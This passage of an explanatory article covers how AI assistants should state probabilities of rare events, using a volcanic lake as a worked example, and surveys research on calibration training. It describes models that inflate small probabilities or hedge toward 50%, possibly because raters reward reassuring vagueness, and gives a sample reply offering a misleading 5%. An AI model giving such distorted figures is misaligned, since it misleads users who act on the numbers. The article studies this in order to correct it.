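| Word only | 40% | 37.2% |
| Word and numbers | 69% | 9.0% |
| Numbers only | 69% | 5.8% |

Among people who saw only words, the median estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" were almost the same, at or close to 50%. The scenario's mention of "half" of the civilians may have pulled estimates toward 50%, but it appeared in all three formats, so it can't explain the difference between formats.

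A quarter of those who answered 50 after seeing only words gave the same number for the lowest and highest probability the analyst could have meant. If they had used 50 to mean "I have no idea", we would expect them to give a wide range. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people don't think of probability words as quantities. So an answer of 50 may express ignorance in one survey and a failure to connect a word with any number in another.

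Adding numbers to a word helped a great deal, but adding a word to the numbers did not help and may even do harm. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the risks of a cancer treatment. Some people read a word with a number, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and others read only the number. Both groups tended to overestimate the risks, but the group that saw the word overestimated them much more.

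An assistant should therefore always give a number for the lake, and it can leave out "very unlikely". However, Mandel and Irwin's lowest range was 10% to 40%, so their experiment doesn't show how well people understand 0.1%. Assistants, like people, may also favor words out of habit. Several studies have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers.

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

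The limited research that van der Bles and colleagues reviewed suggests that admitting uncertainty doesn't necessarily put people off, though an assistant or its developer might fear that users will stop trusting it if it gives a number or admits how little it knows. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) tested whether forecasters seem more credible when they use numbers or words.

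When forecasters gave an event a low probability and it happened anyway, they lost less credibility if they had used numbers rather than words. If the event didn't happen, they gained more credibility by having used words. For high probabilities, the format made no difference.

If the chance of a release is 0.1% per decade, about 999 in 1,000 lakes will have no release in that time. So if these results apply to assistants, an assistant would nearly always seem more credible saying "unlikely" than "1 in 1,000", even though the number is more informative. Developers who train on users' ratings could therefore end up rewarding the less informative answer.

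Collins and Mandel also found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while the reverse is true of numbers. "A release is unlikely" suggests staying and "there is some chance of a release" suggests caution, yet both are true when the probability is 0.1%. An assistant that wants to give advice should state it openly next to the number, so that the user can tell the two apart.

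Too much trust may be the greater danger. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and others in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations raised their confidence whether or not the answers were right. A detailed reply about the lake could therefore seem better supported than it is, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

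In January 2026, Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic says the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. In the passage on calibration, Anthropic asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, to acknowledge a lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has".

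That passage implies a distinction between adding a qualifier and changing the number, though it doesn't state it. "Though I know little about this lake" admits ignorance, while writing 5% after working out 0.1% conveys a belief that the assistant doesn't hold. Anthropic also says that Claude's final response shouldn't contradict reasoning it has completed, which would rule out adding a few percentage points at the end to be safe.

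However, an honesty rule can't prevent every inflated number. If training has affected the model's reasoning so that it arrives at 5%, it can report that figure sincerely and still be wrong. Only the requirement to follow the evidence covers this case, and we can check whether the model meets it by comparing its probabilities with how often the events happen.

The constitution also warns against "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague or noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy or placate people, and it says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe choice. An assistant that replied "it's impossible to say" merely to avoid being wrong about the lake would violate both principles.

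An earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent document, included the guideline "Express uncertainty", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the update of 29 October 2026, which organises the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these values, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about.

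The update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, but Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. A general duty to be truthful about uncertainty leaves much to the model's judgment. "Perhaps 5%, but I'm very unsure" is truthful about being unsure, so a rater who checked only for that would approve of it.

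### Three answers about the lake

The user asks how likely the lake is to release a deadly cloud of gas in the next ten years. One possible reply gives a middling percentage:

> Scientists haven't studied this lake closely, so it's hard to say for certain. Volcanic lakes can release dangerous amounts of gas, as Lake Nyos did in 1986. I'd put the chance at perhaps 5% over the next ten years, but that's a rough guess.

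The reply's figure of 5% is fifty times the best estimate, although the rest of the reply is true and every sentence sounds responsible. Calling the figure a "rough guess" doesn't convey that it is probably too high. The reply also mentions the most famous disaster but leaves out the hundreds of lakes where nothing happened. It could lead the authorities to move the village despite its qualifiers.

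Another reply gives no number:

> I don't know. There isn't enough information about this lake to estimate a probability.

This avoids giving the user a false number. It is better than the 5% answer for someone who can ask a volcanologist, because it gives them a reason to do so. But the claim that nobody could estimate a probability is false, since the records of other lakes support a rough estimate. The reply also leaves a user who has nobody else to ask to guess. Worried users may be especially likely to get such a reply. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and others in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious.

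A fuller reply could read:

> My best estimate is about 1 in 1,000 over the next ten years, which is roughly the chance of tossing ten heads in a row with a fair coin. I'm very unsure of that figure, because I know of no measurements of this lake's deep water and I'm relying on records from other volcanic lakes. For most lakes I know this little about, I'd expect the true chance to be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. If a survey of the deep water found a lot of dissolved carbon dioxide, I'd raise my estimate to about 1 in 25. If it found very little, I'd lower it to about 1 in 5,000. If you ever see animals dying near the shore, I'd urge you to go to higher ground and warn the authorities.

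The assistant gives the number first, so a user who reads only the first sentence still gets the most useful part. It then describes how weak the evidence is without changing the number, and explains what the range refers to. The figure of 1 in 25 lies outside the range but doesn't contradict it, because the range covers most such lakes and a survey would find that much gas in only a few.

Ten heads in a row is a useful comparison because its probability, 1 in 1,024, is almost the same as the estimate, and because people aren't afraid of coins. The close match matters because the tournament surveys suggest that examples may pull people's numbers toward them. Lightning, at 1 in 300,000, might make the lake seem safer than the estimate implies, and a die landing on six would make it seem far more dangerous.

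The reply also has weaknesses. It contains six probabilities, which is a lot for someone who dislikes numbers, and its length may lead readers to trust it more than they should. The figures depend on the stipulated record of 500 lakes, so an assistant answering about a real lake would need its own counts. Researchers could test the reply by showing it to people, then asking what they think the chance is and whether they would move, pay for a survey or do nothing.

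### A casual question and a medical one

Someone who asks out of curiosity doesn't need three paragraphs:

> I'd put the chance at about 1 in 1,000 over the next ten years, based on other volcanic lakes. I don't know of any measurements of this one, though, so I could be a long way off.

This keeps the number, the period and the reason for doubt, and drops the range, the comparison and the survey. The assistant can offer those if the user asks for more.

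Even a short answer should give the chance over the period that matters to the user. A user who plans to walk past the lake on Saturday needs the chance for that day rather than the ten-year figure. If a 1 in 1,000 chance over ten years is spread evenly over about 3,650 days, the chance for a single day is roughly 1 in 3.7 million. The assistant could say "about 1 in 4 million for a day's visit".

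An answer about a medical side effect also has to take the individual into account. Suppose 3,000 people took a new medicine in trials, none had a severe allergic reaction, and a patient asks how likely one is (the figures are invented).

> None of the 3,000 people in the trials had a severe allergic reaction. My best estimate of the risk is about 1 in 6,000, but the trials can't rule out a risk as high as 1 in 1,000. Your own risk may be higher if you've reacted badly to a similar medicine, so your doctor or pharmacist should know if you have. If your face or throat swells or you have trouble breathing after taking it, you need to call emergency services immediately.

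The 1 in 6,000 estimate comes from the Jeffreys formula, 0.5/(3,000 + 1), and 1 in 1,000 comes from the rule of three. If related medicines had a longer record, the assistant should start from that record instead. A cautious-sounding 5% would be wrong, because at that rate about 150 of the 3,000 trial participants would have had severe reactions, and none did. It could also scare the patient away from a treatment they need.

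If the assistant told a patient only that the risk of a reaction was "up to 1 in 1,000", the patient might mistake that upper limit for the assistant's estimate. If it called the reaction "rare" without giving a number, the patient would have to guess whether that meant 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

### A checklist for judging an answer

A reader can use these questions to check any reply about a very unlikely event. A short answer may reasonably skip the sixth, eighth and ninth, but an answer that fails the third will mislead people even if it does well on the rest.

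1. **Event and period.** Does the answer make clear what would count as the event, and over what time?
2. **Best estimate.** Does it give a single number, and not just "possible", "unlikely" or a bare range?
3. **Count.** If the assistant gave the same number for every similar case, how many events would that imply? For the 500 lakes, 5% per decade implies 250 releases in a century, and people saw two.
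4. **Qualifiers.** If you cross out every expression of modesty, does the number still match the evidence?
5. **Allowance for error.** If the assistant raised the number in case it was wrong, does it name the error and say how likely that error is?
6. **Range.** Does the answer say what the range covers, and is the upper end there for a reason?
7. **Reason for ignorance.** Does it say what nobody has measured, so that the reader won't mistake weak evidence for a higher risk?
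8. **Comparison.** Is the comparison event about as likely as the estimate?
9. **New evidence.** Does the answer name a finding that would change the estimate, and say by roughly how much?
10. **Advice.** If the answer recommends something, does it do so openly and not through the choice of words or a larger number?

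## Correcting and training models that hedge

A developer whose model gives inflated probabilities for rare events can correct them after the model answers, or train the model to give better ones. Correction is far easier, since it takes one line of arithmetic.

### Stretching the numbers

The usual correction is Platt scaling. In its one-parameter form, it multiplies the log odds of every forecast by a constant *a*, which turns a stated probability *p* into

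*p*ᵃ/(*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

If *a* is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%. With *a* = 1.73, the results are:

| Stated probability | Log odds (base 10) | Multiplied by 1.73 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | −0.60 | −1.04 | 8.3% |
| 5% | −1.28 | −2.21 | 0.6% |
| 2% | −1.69 | −2.93 | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | −3.00 | −5.20 | 0.0006% |

Alur and colleagues applied this to the Bridgewater forecasting system. On the ForecastBench questions, the Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076, which took the system from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead. They took the constant, √3, from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to the benchmark. When they fitted it to a different set of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104. Metaculus, which runs tournaments for bots, found that the same kind of correction improved its bots' Brier scores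 by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones.

It is tempting to read these gains as proof that preference training makes models hedge. But Alur and colleagues also stretched the superforecasters' median forecasts, and the best constant for them was 1.72, almost the same as √3. Nobody has put superforecasters through preference training. (The best constant for the AI system was higher, at 2.27, so it may have had some extra hedging to undo.)

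Combined forecasts may need to be moved further from 50% even if no individual forecaster hedges. Suppose two agents start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times likelier if the event is coming. Each agent then forecasts 80%, so their average is also 80%. But the two pieces of evidence together give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Platt scaling raises the average to 92%, which is close to 94%.

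This justification fails for the lake. If ten agents look for news about it, find nothing and all answer 0.04%, they have no separate evidence to combine, so 0.04% is still the right answer. The correction would change it to about 1 in 770,000, because the correction pushes forecasts away from 50%, but the sensible starting point for a rare event is its base rate.

The measured gains also came mostly from less extreme forecasts. Alur and colleagues found the largest improvements for forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. They point out that the correction makes a forecast worse if it started on the wrong side of 50%. For small probabilities, being on the right side isn't enough. Under the log score, lowering 5% to 0.6% helps only if fewer than about 2.1% of the events given 5% actually happen, so the correction would make calibrated 5% forecasts worse.

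One constant also can't correct every kind of hedge. Moving the softened forecast that Alur and colleagues describe from 60% back to 85% would require *a* to be 4.3. And if a model answers 5% both for a lake with a 0.04% risk and for one with a 5% risk, any correction will give the two lakes the same number. A developer would need a set of rare events to fit the correction on, and the model would already have to give different answers for events with different risks.

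### Capping the numbers

Makers of forecasting bots often limit how extreme a forecast can be, for instance by raising anything below 1% to 1% and lowering anything above 99% to 99%. In a survey after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the prize winners said they capped forecasts. Among the winners, capping was correlated with higher scores, with a coefficient of 0.48. Capping may not have caused the higher scores, because careful bot makers probably do several things well. Winners who calculated base rates rigorously also tended to score higher.

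Still, a cap limits the penalty when a model is confidently wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes a small model that was asked whether Israel or Iran would break a ceasefire by a certain date. A news summary from another model misstated what had happened, and the small model answered 100%. The market price implied 0.6%. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty under the log score is infinite for an answer of 100% but 4.6 nats for 99%. Bots also sometimes misread an open question as already settled or confuse units, and one Metaculus competitor lost 80 points on a single question because of a unit mix-up.

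Suppose a bot answers 0.04% to many questions like the one about the lake. If all those answers are right, raising them to 1% increases the expected log loss by about 0.008 nats per question. But if the bot has misread a question and the event is in fact certain, answering 1% reduces the loss by 3.2 nats. Raising the answers therefore lowers the average loss if more than about one in 385 comes from such a misreading. At that rate, about 0.3% of the events would happen, so 0.3% would be a better answer than either 0.04% or 1%.

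A cap is therefore a crude allowance for error, and the earlier objections to a minimum probability apply to it. It makes the model overstate the probability of anything rarer than the cap, by a factor of 25 in the lake example, and no evidence of safety can bring the estimate below it. That may be acceptable in a tournament, where the cap prevents a ruinous score. An assistant can do better by checking that it has read the question correctly. If a developer keeps the cap anyway, the assistant should write "below 1%" rather than "1%", so that the user doesn't mistake the limit for an estimate.

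### Rewarding calibrated probabilities

Training can also reward good probabilities directly. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a question, reasons about it, and writes an answer with the probability that the answer is correct. For a forecast, it writes only the probability of the event.
2. A program checks the answer, or looks up whether the event happened.
3. A proper scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a reward. One common formula is *y* − (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns −0.81 if the model gave it 90%, but only −0.01 if the model gave it 10%.
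4. The program compares several responses to the same question and adjusts the model so that the responses with higher rewards become more likely.

Unlike in preference training, no rater judges how modest or confident the response sounds.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried, without success, the confidence-threshold scheme that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. Their small, four-billion-parameter model refused to answer about equally often at every threshold, and too often even when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

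They then had the model state a probability and averaged the reward over all the thresholds a user might have. If every threshold from 0% to 100% is equally common, the average is the formula in step 3. That reward does little for rare events because only 1% of the thresholds lie below 1%. A model therefore gains almost nothing by distinguishing 0.04% from 1%, although the villagers' decisions may depend on a threshold in that range. Wu and colleagues also tried weighting thresholds near 0% and 100% more heavily, in proportion to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). This produces a logarithmic reward, in which the thresholds between 0.01% and 0.1% count about as much as those between 0.1% and 1%.

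On a set of very hard maths problems, the model's calibration error was 56 percentage points after ordinary training for correct answers and 18 after training with the Brier-type reward, with no loss of accuracy. The improvement partly carried over to factual questions, which the training had not included, and the error there fell from 82 points to 46. But a correct answer was a fairly rare event on those questions, at only 6%, and the model still greatly overstated the probability of being right.

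Changing what the model has to write can also help. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to list all the possible answers and divide 100% among them, adding "None of the above" when the answers could not all be listed. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 14 points with this method and 26 when it gave a single answer and a probability. The advantage shrank but remained after reinforcement learning on smaller models. The method prevents the incoherence seen earlier, when models' confidence in four options added up to 200% or more. For the lake, the equivalent would be to divide 100% among the 500 lakes and "no release at any of them". With only "release" and "no release" as options, a model could still answer 5% and 95%, since these add up to 100%.

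### Numbers that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models assigned one of a few high confidence values to most of their answers. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, and the pattern was the same for wrong answers. When they trained one of the models with the reward in step 3, its calibration error fell, but it became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training had mostly shifted its confidence among a few common values. From an easier maths test to a harder one, its success rate dropped by 39% but its average confidence dropped by only 10%.

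This happens because the update's push toward a number equals that number's reward advantage multiplied by how often the model already writes it. Suppose a model nearly always answers 5% for lakes like the user's and writes 0.04%, the better answer, once in 10,000 responses. Under the Brier score, 0.04% has an advantage of about 0.0025, so the push toward it is about 0.00000025. With 16 responses per question, a typical group size, 0.04% would appear in about one group out of 600.

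Wang, Luo and colleagues addressed this by adding a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the response was right, or 0 if it was wrong. Then they trained on equal numbers of examples for each target value. This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five training methods they tested. For rare events, a developer would presumably have to include examples with answers like "1 in 2,500", which nobody seems to have tried.

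### Rewards that push too far

Some training methods lower small probabilities for the wrong reason. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular way to carry out step 4, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. This division causes trouble when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a model's forecasts that a lake will release gas are 4%, 5% and 6%. The Brier rewards of adjacent forecasts differ by about 0.001 if the lake stays quiet and about 0.019 if it releases gas. The larger differences make up for the rarity of releases, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the differences about the same size in both cases.

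*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the target the model ends up learning. If the model's forecasts are all close together, the target odds are roughly the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently gives. A model that correctly says 5%, or 1 to 19, is therefore pushed toward 1 to 361, or 0.3%, and then lower still. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) had already shown the effect in practice. Models trained with GRPO to predict chance outcomes became highly overconfident, while two methods without the division produced well-calibrated models. A developer who saw only the answers about rare events might think GRPO had stopped the model from hedging.

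Limits on the reward can have a similar effect. Because the log score's penalty can be infinite, developers cap it. Levy capped it at 5 nats in training that compared forecasts with market prices. If a developer used the same cap but scored forecasts against single outcomes, 0% would be the best answer for any event with a true probability below about 1.8%, so the model would learn to call the lake's release impossible. At a true probability of 1.8%, a forecast of 0% would lose 5 nats in 1.8% of cases and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of 0.09 nats, about the same as a forecast of 1.8%.

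### Learning from events that happen once

A single outcome is a noisy training signal, because even a perfect forecast of 20% scores badly one time in five. Levy tested the effect of this noise using school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version of a small model was rewarded for coming close to the true answer. For another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage, drew a random yes or no with that probability, and rewarded the model for coming close to the result. The first version got about 75% of the problems right and the second about 65%. A third version, rewarded only for using the correct format, got about 67%, so training on the random results seems to have been worse than not rewarding accuracy at all.

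Models that Levy trained on the outcomes of real events ended up answering 50% to every question. They learned to hedge this fully without any rater who preferred hedging. Levy attributes this to the noise, and added in October 2026 that the experiments used GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which weakens the outcome-based results.

Ye and colleagues had more success with single outcomes. They used a much larger model, left out the division, and let the model search for news at several dates before each of 1,028 events. On 230 later events, the model's Brier score, summed over the options in each question, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771. When they restored the division, the model picked the right outcome about as often, but its probabilities got worse.

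Market prices are a less noisy training target. Levy used prices from 512 Polymarket questions to train models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their forecasts came closer to the market than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger but now old model. But questions about an unstudied lake have no market prices to train on.

### Where the rare events would come from

If all 1,028 of Ye and colleagues' training events had been as improbable as a release from the lake, probably none would have happened, and answering 0% every time would have scored best in training. A developer would need about 25,000 independent questions of that kind to see ten such events, but real training sets consist mostly of questions that people found uncertain enough to bet on.

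Developers could train models on forecasts about simulated worlds. Lee and colleagues propose this use for ForecastBench-Sim, because a developer can reward forecasts against an event's frequency over many replays rather than a single outcome. Replaying ten game years of the simulated city takes about a tenth of a second on one processor core. Running 25,000 replays takes about 46 minutes, enough for an event with a 0.04% chance per replay to occur about ten times.

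Nobody has yet tested whether a model trained this way would forecast real events better. Lee and colleagues warned in their earlier paper on the benchmark that skill at its strategy game may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents. A model could also memorise how often meltdowns happen in SimCity. Varying the rules between worlds would make that harder. The training set would need common events as well as rare ones, because a model that saw only rare events could get high rewards by answering 0.1% to every question.

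### A test plan for developers

Whatever method a developer uses, the same test can show whether it worked:

1. Collect questions with known probabilities from 0.01% to 5%. Some should be calculations about dice or lotteries, some should state a record like that of the 500 lakes, and some should come from simulated worlds. The first two kinds supply all the information needed, so missing knowledge can't excuse an inflated answer.
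2. Add questions about moderately likely and nearly certain events, and don't tell the model which kind it is getting.
3. Ask each question alone, in a new conversation, as a percentage and as "1 in N". Ask for the chance that the event won't happen, too. Allow answers below 1%, and leave example probabilities out of the prompt.
4. Give the same questions to the base model and to the versions before and after the new training.
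5. Use the log score, and compare forecasts with the known probabilities and not with single outcomes. Count answers of exactly 0% separately, so that no cap on the penalty can hide them.
6. Check whether the numbers fell only where they were too high.

The last step guards against the problem seen in the strategy game Freeciv, where low numbers for everything earned good scores on rare events. Across the 24 models, average forecasts for rare and mid-range events had a rank correlation of 0.94, while the accuracy rankings for the two had a correlation of −0.70. These invented answers show how the patterns differ:

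| Pattern | True chance 0.04% | True chance 50% | True chance 99.96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled toward the middle | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Low everywhere | 0.04% | 20% | 60% |
| High for whatever the question names | 5% | 65% | 99.99% |
| Stretched too far | 0.0001% | 50% | 99.9999% |

Judged on the first column alone, the model that is low everywhere looks perfect.

A developer can test whether a question's subject raises a model's estimate by asking two questions with the same numbers. The first could describe 500 lakes that had two deadly gas releases in a century, and the second 500 pumps that had two harmless breakdowns in a century. The developer then asks for the chance that a particular lake will release gas, or a particular pump will break down, in the next ten years. Both answers should be about 0.04%. If the model answers 0.04% for the pump but 5% for the lake, it can do the arithmetic,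 so the developer should look for the cause in how it responds to danger.
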